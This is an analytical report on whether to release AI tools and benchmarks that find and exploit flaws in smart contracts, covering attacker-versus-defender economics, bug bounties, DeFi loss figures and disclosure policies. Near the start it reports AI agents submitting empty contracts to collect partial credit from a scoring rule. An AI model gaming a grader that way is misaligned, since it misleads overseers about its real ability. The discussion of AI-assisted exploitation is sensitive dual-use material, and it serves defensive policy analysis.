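The records of past thefts in a benchmark are already public, but the scoring software would help attackers a little. Someone building an attack agent needs to know whether each change improves it, and they can test this with a benchmark that automatically checks for profit. The results could also help train a model.

Building a reliable scoring system takes work. An early version of *CyberChainBench* gave agents partial credit for code that merely compiled, and some agents submitted empty contracts to get it. The researchers had to change the rule so that only real profit counted. Anyone who downloads the finished software avoids that work. The researchers' defence that attackers gain nothing new is therefore weaker for the scoring system than for the old exploits, even though a competent group could build its own scoring system from the same public archive.

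This benchmark also gives defenders a way to test repairs, which is less common. A repair passes only if it stops the original attack and lets ordinary transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs stopped nearly 99% of the attacks, but only about 1% of the repairs also kept the contract working for its users. The best overall agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair. A way to check proposed repairs is therefore especially useful to defenders, and thieves have little need for it.

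### How far open-weight models trail

Safeguards on the best closed models can keep an ability from thieves only until comparable open-weight models appear, because a company's safeguards don't bind people who run an open-weight model themselves.

In security work, open-weight models now trail the frontier by about half a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model on its security index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, estimated the gap at four to seven months. The gap in general ability is smaller, averaging four months since January, according to Epoch AI.

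These are averages across many kinds of security task, and results for contracts may differ. In *CyberChainBench*, the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 36.6% on exploitation, not far behind GPT-5.5's 43.7%, and did just as well on the easiest cases. It was much further behind on detection, at 22.6% against 37.5%, and on repair, at 7.4% against 23.4%. The other open-weight models did worse, and one scored under 4% on exploitation. The researchers had special access to the closed models, with safety filters switched off where possible, so these models probably scored higher than the versions ordinary customers use would have. A thief who rents a closed model may run into those filters, so the practical gap between open and closed models could be smaller than the gap in scores.

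Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models took the usual time to catch up, one of similar ability would arrive around October or November. That is an extrapolation, and catching up could take longer because Mythos Preview is so far ahead of the trend.

A published scaffold could matter most during this delay. Someone limited to open-weight models has more to gain from good software around the model than someone who can use the best closed model. The results for GPT-4o in *EvoPoC* suggest the gain could be large, at least on past thefts, but the researchers did not test current open-weight models.

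### Will attackers build the tools anyway?

Xiao and colleagues argued for releasing SCONE-bench on the grounds that attackers will build such tools anyway, and some researchers now treat that argument as settled. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), which looks for ways to protect public contract code from AI scanning, assumes that attackers have their own models and analysis tools. That assumption is sensible when designing a defence, because one that stops only badly equipped thieves is of little use. But it isn't evidence of how many thieves have such tools, and the risk added by publishing a tool depends on that number.

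The argument is strongest for skilled groups. An organised group that already steals from contracts can presumably build what small research teams have built, so a release mostly saves it time. If a published scaffold would let the group steal an extra $2 million a month, and building its own would take three months, the release adds about $6 million in thefts, however long the group goes on stealing afterwards. If the group already has a comparable scaffold, the release adds nothing.

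Many novices would never build a tool themselves, so the release gives them an ability they would otherwise lack until a general model could do the whole job on request. That may add more harm per person than saving an expert a few months, and there are many more novices than experts. But novices may compete for the same easily exploited contracts, and a thief who has the tool still has to get the money out and hide it, which the benchmarks don't test.

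How much a novice gains also depends on how complete the release is. In SCONE-bench the agent works without human help, so the user's skill matters much less once the software is running. A complete harness with a ready-made agent could therefore give a novice most of its measured ability. A paper describing the design mainly helps skilled attackers, who are the most likely to have an alternative already. None of these tests measured what novices could do with the tools.

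Withholding a scaffold is unlikely to keep its abilities from either group permanently. Cheng and colleagues expect that writing exploits will need far less specialist knowledge as models like Mythos Preview spread. If the figures Cecuro published in February 2026 are right, a specialised scaffold on GPT-5.1 far outperformed a basic agent on the same model. By May 2026, Mythos Preview with a basic harness could exploit the flaws behind every recent theft in Anthropic's test, though the public couldn't yet use it. If open-weight models take roughly another half a year to catch up, withholding a scaffold might delay attackers by somewhat less than a year for ordinary contracts. This estimate is rough because the tests used different cases and scoring rules, and the delay prevents losses only if someone uses it to repair contracts or move assets out of them.

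## Do attackers or defenders gain more when such tools spread?

Withholding a tool probably only delays its spread, so the decision to release it also depends on what happens once thieves and defenders have equally good tools. Gervais and Zhou studied this case for A1 with a short economic model and found that a thief could profit from contracts a tenth the size of those an honest searcher would need.

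### A race between equals

In the model, an attacker and a defender run the same tool on every new contract. A scan costs c dollars. A fraction ρ of contracts contain a flaw worth V dollars to whoever exploits it, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker who wins takes V. A defender who wins reports the flaw and receives a bug bounty, which is a share b of V. The expected profit from one scan is:

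- Attacker: ρV/2 − c
- Defender: ρbV/2 − c

Setting each profit to zero gives the value at which scanning starts to pay:

- Attacker: V = 2c/ρ
- Defender: V = 2c/(bρ)

Gervais and Zhou assume that a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is exploitable, and the bounty is 10% of the exploit's value. An attacker then breaks even when an exploit is worth 2 × $3 ÷ 0.001, or $6,000. A defender receives only the 10% bounty, so the exploit must be worth $60,000.

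The second threshold divided by the first is 1/b, because the price of a scan and the rarity of flaws cancel out. With a 10% bounty, the second threshold is therefore ten times the first. Cheaper tools lower both thresholds without changing this ratio. At 30 cents a scan, the thresholds would be $600 and $6,000.

The gap matters most for contracts between the two thresholds. If a flaw exposes $30,000, a thief can expect to make $12 per scan, while a bounty hunter, who looks for flaws to collect rewards, can expect to lose $1.50. At $100,000 both can expect a profit, $47 per scan for the thief and $2 for the hunter. In the model, honest searchers therefore have a reason to keep looking at large contracts, though a much weaker one than thieves have.

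Gervais and Zhou also worry about what each side can do with its winnings. Finding one flaw takes about 1,000 scans, or $3,000. A $100,000 theft would fund another 33,000 scans, while a $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would fund only 3,300. Because of this gap, they expect defensive scanning to become unsustainable and warn that attackers could come to dominate. Their conclusion is weaker than their arithmetic because defenders don't have to fund scans from bounties alone. Security firms have paying customers, and a bounty hunter with a small but positive expected profit can look for investors.

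Some of the inputs are rough. The paper gives $3 as the 95th percentile of the cost of running o3-pro, its most expensive model, but gives the average as $3.59. The formulas also assume that one side always finds the flaw, but o3-pro succeeded in only about 54% of its runs. If each side had an independent 54% chance of finding the flaw and they split the ties, each would win about 40% of the time. The thresholds would rise to roughly $7,600 and $76,000, still ten times apart.

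### A project protecting its own funds

The formula for defenders describes only bounty hunters, but elsewhere in the paper Gervais and Zhou also count people who can pause a service as defenders. A project that scans its own contracts can save the whole sum at risk, which is much more than a reward. For such a project, b in the formula becomes 1, so it breaks even at $6,000, the same as the thief.

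Zhou advises projects to scan themselves because the value at stake for both project teams and attackers is "the entire TVL", as Zhou told The Register, while white-hats often get no more than 10%. A team that waits for outsiders to report flaws is therefore trusting them to take the smaller sum.

Projects can also scan before deployment, when a thief cannot strike first. The formula then no longer includes the even odds, and the threshold falls to c/ρ, or $3,000. Daily scans after deployment, at $3 each, would cost about $1,100 a year, which is very little for a service that holds millions.

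But a clean scan doesn't mean the contract is safe. For several past thefts, A1 managed to reproduce the attack in only one of 12 attempts, so a thief who tries more often, or waits for a better model, may find what the project missed. This supports Zhou's advice to keep scanning.

Some teams also have little reason to scan their contracts. Most of the money in a contract belongs to its users, and an anonymous developer who has moved on to another token may not care if they lose it. Only outsiders are likely to defend such a contract, and if it offers no bounty (b = 0), honest searching never pays, however much money the contract holds.

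### Costs that only one side pays

A thief doesn't keep all of V either. The thief has to launder stolen funds before spending them safely, and runs some risk of prison. If laundering and the risk of prison reduce the thief's share of the haul to k, the gap between the thresholds becomes k/b. A thief who expects to keep half would therefore have a fivefold advantage over a hunter on a 10% bounty.

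Legal risk probably accounts for little of that reduction. The Register cited an estimate that the authorities act on 0.05% of cybercrime. At that rate, the risk of punishment alone would make a $100,000 theft no better than a $10,000 bounty only if the thief regarded punishment as equivalent to losing $180 million. The chance of getting caught may be higher for a large theft on a public ledger, but it would have to be far higher to make the bounty as attractive as the theft.

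Most people who could steal from a contract would not, even if they were sure to get away with it. Zhou told The Register that this kind of modelling usually assumes all players are financially rational. That assumption is sensible when designing a defence, but it overstates how many people would use a published tool to steal.

Defenders also have to pay someone to check each report, a cost that Gervais and Zhou acknowledge they left out. A thief only needs the simulated attack to be profitable, but a project has to understand the flaw and decide what to do about it. Suppose a tool raises a false alarm on one contract in 100, and each alarm takes $300 of an engineer's time to dismiss. That adds $3 to the average cost of a scan, doubling it to $6, so a project scanning its own contract would break even at $12,000 instead of $6,000. A1's false alarms should be rarer than that because of its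 profit test.

AI has made the checking problem worse by flooding bounty programmes with poor reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how the platforms have responded. Immunefi, the main platform for crypto projects, limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a first payment. Another platform, Cantina, asks for a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. These rules make work harder for honest researchers but don't hinder thieves, who don't file reports.

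Oyama and colleagues modelled how stricter rules affect a company that leaves its bounty unchanged. In their main example, the rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the company's total costs rise by about 9%, because attackers reach more flaws first. If reports are expensive enough to process, the savings outweigh the extra damage. The processing cost at which the rules start to help is higher for companies with more to lose from a breach, which suggests that a DeFi service holding large sums should be wary of stricter rules.

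After checking a report, a project still has to fix the flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that the economics of AI bug-finding depend on what defenders can act on, from a first suspicion to an accepted fix. AI agents struggle most with fixes on the hardest cases in *CyberChainBench*, where the best model at repair produced a working fix only 11% of the time, while the top models' exploitation scores stayed above 25%.

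### How defence changes the odds

The A1 model fixes each side's chance of winning at one half, but the odds should depend on how hard each side searches for flaws, as they do in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026). In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how much searching is worthwhile.

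If the defender finds flaws and ends break-ins fast enough, the attacker's best response is not to search. This happens when D, the defender's speed at finding flaws multiplied by its speed at ending break-ins, reaches a threshold θ. Below θ, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − √(D/θ). When D is a quarter of θ, the attacker succeeds half the time, as in the A1 model, and the defender would have to quadruple D to deter the attacker completely.

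The value of θ rises with the size of the prize and falls as searching becomes more expensive for the attacker. Cheap attack tools therefore raise the amount of defence needed, and the contracts that hold the most money need the most defence. The model fits contracts imperfectly because it assumes an attacker gains more the longer a break-in lasts. A thief can empty a contract in seconds, so ending the break-in quickly may save nothing, and the defender has to rely on finding the flaw first.

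### How much time defenders have

Gervais and Zhou also measured how long the flaws behind 19 past thefts had been open before the thief struck. They replayed the blockchain's history to find when each attack would first have worked. They then paired these periods at random with A1's running times, 100,000 times for each model, and counted how often A1 would have finished before the theft. They repeated the calculation with A1 starting up to seven days late.

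The paper's abstract reports an 86–89% probability of success with immediate detection, dropping to 6–21% after a week's delay. These ranges aren't comparable, because the first is the chance that A1 finishes in time, whether or not it finds anything, while the second is the chance that it finishes in time and produces a working exploit. For o3-pro, the comparable starting figure is 46.5%, which is an 85.9% chance of finishing in time multiplied by a 54.2% success rate.

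| Delay before A1 starts | Chance that o3-pro finishes in time and succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 46.5% |
| 1 hour | 45.3% |
| 6 hours | 38.1% |
| 12 hours | 30.0% |
| 1 day | 27.0% |
| 3 days | 24.0% |
| 7 days | 21.0% |

Starting a week late reduces the best model's chance of success by a little over half, a much smaller drop than a reader would infer from the abstract. About three-quarters of that loss comes in the first day, so a defender gains far more by moving the start from the day after deployment to the day itself than by moving it from the seventh day to the third.

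These figures also conflict with the paper's statement that half the windows lasted more than 24 days. If that were true, at least half would still have been open after a week, but the results imply that only about 39% were. A median of 24 hours fits the results much better, since about half were still open after one day. If 24 hours is correct, defenders have far less time than the text suggests.

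The paper's separate estimate of whether routine scanning makes money, allowing for delays and failed attempts, has a similar problem. According to the text, o3-pro stays profitable with one exploitable contract in 1,000 and a 30-day delay, and Zhou repeated this to The Register. But according to a caption, the necessary rate is six in 1,000. The higher rate looks more plausible. The calculation caps revenue at $20,000 per exploit, so after only a week's delay, a scan at the lower rate would bring in at most 0.001 × 21% × $20,000, or $4.20. It would cost at least $6, including $3 for overheads.

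All the timing results assume that only defenders have A1. Gervais and Zhou say that attackers would behave differently if they had it too, and that the old data would no longer apply. Publishing a tool like A1 could therefore shorten the windows that make it useful for defence. The sample also includes only contracts that thieves robbed, so it leaves out flaws that somebody fixed first. Even a defender who finishes the analysis in time still has to move the money to safety.

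### What a real search cost in 2025

The Anthropic project's search for zero-days gives real costs to compare with the model. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues spent $3,476 running GPT-5 once over all 2,849 contracts, or $1.22 each. It found two flaws, or about one in 1,400 contracts, which is fairly close to the one in 1,000 that Gervais and Zhou assumed. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and yielded $1,847 in simulation, for a net profit of $109.

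A bounty hunter paid 10% of the $3,694 at risk from the two flaws would have earned about $369 and, after paying for the search, lost more than $3,100. If the developers of these small contracts had all paid to scan their own, each would have spent a trivial amount, but together they would have spent $3,476 to protect $3,694.

The $109 profit is fragile because it depends on just two flaws. One of them was worth about $2,500 when the agent found it, but could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. The costs cover only the use of the model, not the thief's time or the expense of laundering.

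The search could also cost less. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues describe their costs as a rough upper bound because they did little to narrow the list of contracts. Across four generations of Claude, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same budget would buy about 3.4 times as many exploits. Later models also succeed much more often, so a thief repeating the search today would probably make more than $109 per exploit.

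### Raising the bounty

Since the gap between thieves and hunters is a factor of 1/b, the most direct way to narrow it is to pay larger bounties. A 20% bounty would lower the hunter's threshold from $60,000 to $30,000, and a 50% bounty would lower it to $12,000. A 100% bounty would remove the gap, but the project would then pay as much for the report as it would have lost to the theft.

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) sets out the economic model that Oyama and colleagues extend. In it, bounty hunters and thieves race to find the same flaws, and a higher bounty makes the hunters more likely to win. The best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the cost of a breach and with what attackers can earn relative to their effort, and it falls when hunters also work for reputation. If published tools reduce the effort an attack takes, projects should raise their bounties.

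Google's bug bounty programme offers some evidence of how strongly researchers respond to higher rewards. In July 2024 the company raised its top rewards by about 200%. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the reports it received before and after. The programme received about 13 more bugs a month, an increase of roughly 37%, though the statistics don't show conclusively that the higher rewards caused the rise in the total. The evidence for an effect is better for the most valuable bugs, reports of which clearly increased. Experienced researchers focused on them, and a small number of very productive newcomers joined.

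Google's experience may not fully apply to DeFi, where exploiting a flaw can yield money directly and is therefore a more tempting alternative to claiming a bounty. Oyama and colleagues, however, cite a study by Sridhar and Ng that found the number of reports usually changed little with the reward, based on more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne, a large bounty platform. Sridhar and Ng took this to mean that money isn't most researchers' main motive.

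Immunefi's payouts give a rough idea of current rewards for reporting flaws in crypto. The platform said its programmes prevented 374 threats in July 2026, and its cumulative payouts rose by $2.3 million that month, according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026). That is about $6,100 per threat. The average will include many minor flaws and is a poor guide to the largest rewards, but it is hardly enough to attract someone who could steal millions.

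Immunefi also promotes competitions in which many researchers examine the same code for a share of a prize. It says a critical flaw costs an average of $6,548 to find in a competition, about $66,000 to find in a private audit by a leading firm, and $24.5 million if an attacker finds it first. Immunefi sells the competitions, and the $24.5 million figure exaggerates their advantage, because attackers choose flaws that can make them money and a few enormous thefts pull up the average. But the competitions still look cheap compared with the median loss per exploit in 2025, which Immunefi puts at $1.5 million.

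### Losses in 2026

DeFi exploit losses have fallen over the long term, whereas they might be expected to rise if attackers were gaining the advantage. They fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $680.3 million in 2025, according to Immunefi figures reported in The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%*. The median loss fell by 75%, from $6 million to $1.5 million.

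The figures for 2026 are more mixed. Immunefi put losses across crypto at less than $1 billion for the first half of the year, despite a record number of attacks, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*. Losses were $110 million in July and $742.5 million, across 35 incidents, in September. Immunefi, using DefiLlama's data, called September the worst month of the year so far. The Binance theft in late October was far larger than anything before it.

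Totals also depend on what each firm counts. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* says the ten largest incidents of the first half cost $1.166 billion and made up 83.89% of losses, which implies a total of about $1.39 billion. That is at least $390 million more than Immunefi's figure for the same six months. Beosin included $282 million a wealthy holder lost to deception and $150 million lost at DSJ Exchange in what it classed as a rug pull, in which a service's operators take their customers' money. Without those two incidents, its total would be about $960 million, so differences in scope may explain most of the gap.

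Those two losses and the $99 million that Beosin attributes to leaked private keys did not come from the kind of mistake in public code that flaw-finding agents look for. Together, the three make up about 38% of Beosin's total for the half-year. Such losses make up a much larger share at company-run exchanges. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that stolen keys caused 8.1% of DeFi losses in 2025, while exchanges lost more than $1.6 billion through infrastructure failures, a category that includes stolen keys. A single theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for $1.5 billion of that, more than twice the year's losses from DeFi exploits.

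### Is AI behind the attacks?

Several security firms say AI is at least partly behind recent attacks. Beosin reports that attackers are using it to scan large numbers of old contracts for flaws. It counted 33 attacks on outdated tokens and contracts on BNB Chain in the first half of 2026, with losses of $10,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Those amounts fit the A1 model fairly well, since the smaller ones fall between $6,000 and $60,000, the range where a thief would scan and a bounty hunter would not. Old contracts are also less likely to have a team that still scans them. But thieves who don't use AI also look for neglected contracts, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that AI was involved.

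The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis similarly argues that language models give attackers a "structural advantage" when developers never published a contract's source code. The models can now interpret the contract's machine code, which used to take a skilled person days, so attackers can examine more contracts than defenders can monitor for suspicious activity. Attackers took at least $36.7 million from such contracts in six months, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*.

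Most of the $36.7 million came from one theft. On 8 January an attacker took $26.2 million from Truebit through a contract that had been on Ethereum without published source code since 2021. The same address had taken a small sum from another service 12 days earlier, and Chainalysis concluded that the attacker was searching methodically. The evidence for that is good, but a patient person with older tools could have searched the same way.

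The Chainalysis findings also support the economic argument about bounties. Several of the robbed projects had not published the code for these contracts and had excluded them from their bounty programmes. Honest researchers therefore had no readable code and no prospect of a reward, while thieves could still take everything. Chainalysis recommends that projects publish their code and extend their bounties to cover it, which would help whether or not the thieves used AI.

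Chainalysis and Beosin sell security services, so they benefit from alarm about AI attackers. Immunefi, which benefits from evidence that bounties work, is more optimistic. Its chief executive, Mitchell Amador, told The Block that "the industry is learning." Both accounts could be true, because small attacks can become more common while losses from large ones fall.

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a theft to A1, SCONE-bench, EVMbench or any other published research tool. This is only weak evidence that the tools are harmless, because such a link would be hard to find. A blockchain records the transactions in an attack but not the software used to write them, and a thief who runs a tool privately with an open-weight model leaves no record with an AI company. Investigators would probably need the thief's computer or a confession to link a theft to a tool.

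### What total losses can reveal about a release

Releasing a tool could do real harm without visibly changing total losses. According to Beosin's figures, incidents outside the ten largest caused about $224 million in losses in the first half of 2026. If a published tool had doubled those losses, the increase would still have been less than the $290 million lost in a single attack on the DeFi service KelpDAO.

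It is just as easy to blame a release for losses it didn't cause. September's losses were nearly seven times July's, but one or two thefts unrelated to a release could cause a swing that large just after it. Losses also depend on how much money the contracts hold. Immunefi tries to correct for this by dividing losses by total value locked, which gives about 0.42% for Ethereum in 2025. This makes years easier to compare, but the ratio doesn't separate thefts caused by flawed code from those caused by stolen keys.

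Even a perfect count of thefts wouldn't show how many would have happened if a tool hadn't been released. If losses fell after its release, defenders might have used it well, or they might have improved for other reasons while the tool helped thieves. Immunefi's count of prevented threats has the same weakness. It rose from 317 in June to 374 in July, possibly because hunters had better tools, more projects had joined, or there were more flaws to find. Thieves might also never have found some of the reported flaws.

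A more useful measure would track only the kinds of flaw a tool can find, in contracts of similar size, and compare the number white-hats reported with the number thieves exploited. How soon thieves attack after a contract is deployed would also help, since an advantage for attackers should show up there first. Isolating the effect of one release would still be hard. The SCONE-bench harness came out about six weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and other capable models soon followed, so any later change in thefts could have come from the harness, the models, or both.

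## What rules does software security offer for disclosing flaws and releasing attack tools?

Nobody can yet tell from total losses whether releasing a tool helps or harms, so builders have mostly defended their decisions with arguments from software security, where people have debated publishing flaws for decades. That field has fairly settled rules for disclosing a single flaw, but it has never agreed on rules for releasing a tool that can attack many targets.

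### One bug and whom to tell

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a popular free program that opens compressed files. If someone uses the program to open a specially made file, whoever made the file gains control of that person's computer. The program's maintainers don't know about the bug, and perhaps nobody else does either.

Under non-disclosure, the researcher tells nobody. This gives attackers no help, but someone else may find the bug and use it, and the maintainers won't fix a bug they don't know about. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes the bug to everyone. Users can then stop opening suspicious files, but attackers learn of the bug when the maintainers do and can start work on an attack before there is a patch, a software update that fixes the bug. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maintainers privately and publishes once there is a patch or a deadline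 has passed.

Earlier research found that neither telling everyone about a flaw at once nor telling nobody is best for society, according to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The field was long divided between full and coordinated disclosure. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that many practitioners considered full disclosure essential to keeping defenders informed, while software vendors preferred private coordination.

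### What a deadline is for

A disclosure deadline stops a vendor, the company or project responsible for the software, from postponing the patch indefinitely. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre that passes reports from finders to vendors, has used one since October 2000, when it announced the deadline on a security mailing list (CERT/CC, 2000). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system.

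CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doesn't expect a shorter one to help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix, because people who find flaws and see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they have to go public themselves to make the vendor act. When CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule for publishing flaws, it continued to withhold exploits, according to Government Technology.

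Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose a longer period. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor met that deadline, the team published details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. A patch on day 47 therefore led to publication on day 77. If there was no patch, the team published on day 90, though a vendor that needed only a little longer could ask for 14 extra days.

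Vendors usually met Project Zero's deadlines. Duo's *The tightrope walk of vulnerability disclosure windows and patch adoption*, written around the time of the 2021 change, reports that the team had recorded 1,797 flaws as fixed and 73 as published without a patch, so vendors fixed about 96% in time. These figures don't show how many vendors would have been as quick without a deadline, and a report from Google may get more attention than one from an unknown researcher.

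The international standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), gives vendors who choose to practise disclosure guidance on receiving reports and telling users about repairs. ISO confirmed in 2024 that the current edition remains valid. The standard is of little use to a finder who can't identify a vendor, or whose vendor ignores reports.

### Shorter deadlines because of AI

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their disclosure deadlines within three days of each other. Both argued that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret while the vendor works on a patch, because AI makes it easier for others to find it.

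Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now publishes every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, with few exceptions. The period is 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days after a patch. Attackers can use language models to compare the old and new code and work out what the patch repaired. They can do this so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and attack as zero, while calling this an imperfect assumption. On that view, withholding details after a patch mostly creates a false sense of secrecy.

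A fixed date is also easier to automate. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in targets where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it is already seeing the same flaws rediscovered more often. The full terms are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If nobody answers a report within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take it to an outside coordinator.

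OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline for publishing a flaw. A security engineer reviews each finding, the company reports it privately to the vendor, and publication usually requires the vendor's consent. OpenAI may publish without consent in some cases, such as when attackers are using the flaw, or when the vendor can't be reached or is unlikely to act. Having no deadline helps small projects that couldn't meet one, but puts less pressure on vendors that could move faster.

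The table applies these rules to the file-opening bug. It assumes that the bug is serious and that the vendor asks for no extension.

| Policy | Publication if a patch appears on day 20 | Publication if no patch appears |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
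| Anthropic, from January 2027 | First details with the patch, full technical details about day 50 | Day 30 |
| OpenAI | Usually when the vendor agrees | No fixed date |

Project Zero's new rule doesn't always lead to earlier publication. In February 2027, a vendor that patches on day 20 will get ten more days before publication than under the old rule. If attackers can already learn the flaw from the patch, those extra days do little for users. Anthropic, by contrast, still waits after a patch before publishing full technical details, though it has cut the wait from 45 days to 30. The wait probably still hinders attackers who lack the skill or tools to study a patch, but it also keeps useful information from defenders.

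### Can vendors keep up?

A shorter deadline protects users only if it makes vendors work faster. Vendors consulted by Project Zero warned that some companies might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. They also worried that engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones that had no deadline. Silvanovich therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

Whether a shorter deadline reduces risk depends on how many vendors meet it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a vendor with a 90-day deadline takes 60 days to release a patch, and attackers have a 20% chance in each 30-day period of finding the flaw themselves. They will find it before the patch 36% of the time. With a 30-day deadline, a vendor that releases the patch on day 30 reduces the risk to 20%. If the vendor misses the deadline, attackers can read about a flaw that has no patch,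 so we can put the risk at 100%. The shorter deadline then lowers the average risk only if more than 80% of vendors meet it. If the chance of rediscovery were 2% per period, more than 98% of vendors would have to meet it.

Faster rediscovery therefore favours shorter deadlines, as Silvanovich and Anthropic argue. The calculation overstates the harm from a missed deadline, since some users will protect themselves once they know about a flaw, and not every published flaw is attacked. But it also leaves out the time users take to install a patch.

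Vendors differ greatly in how fast they can repair flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Many of the reports may have been recent, so this figure doesn't show how many projects would meet a deadline. Anthropic has also had trouble keeping to its own policy. In November it still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

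Mozilla did much better with its web browser, Firefox. Happe and colleagues cite its report of 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. They also describe cURL, a small project whose networking tool runs on billions of devices. It stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports, but the reports have since improved so much that the maintainers spend hours a day on good ones.

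Anthropic tries to reduce this burden by including a proposed patch where it can and by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Someone who downloads a published flaw-finding tool does not have to do either.

Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about whether less serious flaws should get more time. Silvanovich argues that severity changes the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find a flaw, so Project Zero uses one deadline for all. That may be true of untargeted searches, but attackers seeking money have reason to concentrate on valuable targets. If most attackers search that way, Anthropic's extra 15 days for less serious flaws make sense. The extra time also lets maintainers repair the worst flaws first.

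### SATAN and Metasploit

When a tool can attack many programs, there is no single vendor to warn before releasing it. The debate over releasing such tools became public in 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked networked computers for known weaknesses. It could be used both by administrators checking their own networks and by intruders scanning someone else's. SATAN only reported weaknesses, but Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, gave users working exploits and the software to run them.

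One argument for publishing tools like these is that they help defenders who can't afford to hire experts. An administrator who can run the attack can find out which machines it works on and check that a patch has stopped it. A public exploit also makes it harder for a vendor to dismiss a flaw as theoretical. And skilled attackers probably have similar tools already, so secrecy would mainly keep the tools from administrators and less skilled attackers.

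Opponents of release argue that less skilled attackers can use a new tool the day it appears, whereas an administrator who runs it learns only what needs repairing. The administrator may then have to patch hundreds of machines, test that nothing else has broken, and wait for vendors to finish their patches, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

Both arguments can be right, depending on whether a patch exists. Before there is a patch, a working exploit helps attackers immediately, and most users can do little to protect themselves. Once the patch is out, defenders can use the same exploit to check that the patch works. Builders of a collection like Metasploit can wait to add each exploit until the vendor has fixed the flaw, which lets them apply much of coordinated disclosure to each one.

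It is hard to measure whether published exploits cause more attacks. People tend to write exploits for flaws that affect popular software and give an attacker a lot of control, and attackers would favour those flaws anyway. Comparing flaws with and without public exploits would therefore overstate how many attacks publication causes. A better study would take flaws that were already public and compare attacks and patching just before and after somebody released an exploit.

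AI also changes what we could learn from such a study. If attackers can derive a working exploit from a patch almost at once, as Silvanovich assumes, publishing one after the patch gives little extra help to anyone with a good model. Data from when that work took a skilled person days or weeks would then overstate the harm of doing this today. Publishing an exploit before the patch would still do harm.

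### Does the software norm fit AI research?

AI researchers took up this debate in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on that field, arguing that malicious people could easily build such a model and that defenders needed to study one.

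Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) object in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides of the disclosure debate assumed conditions particular to software. They argue that publication adds less danger when attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it, and that it protects people only when defenders learn something new, an effective remedy exists, and the remedy can reach everyone who needs it.

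Software flaws often meet these conditions. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw on their own, which reduces the value of keeping it secret. Openness in software security therefore depends on flaws being easy to repair.

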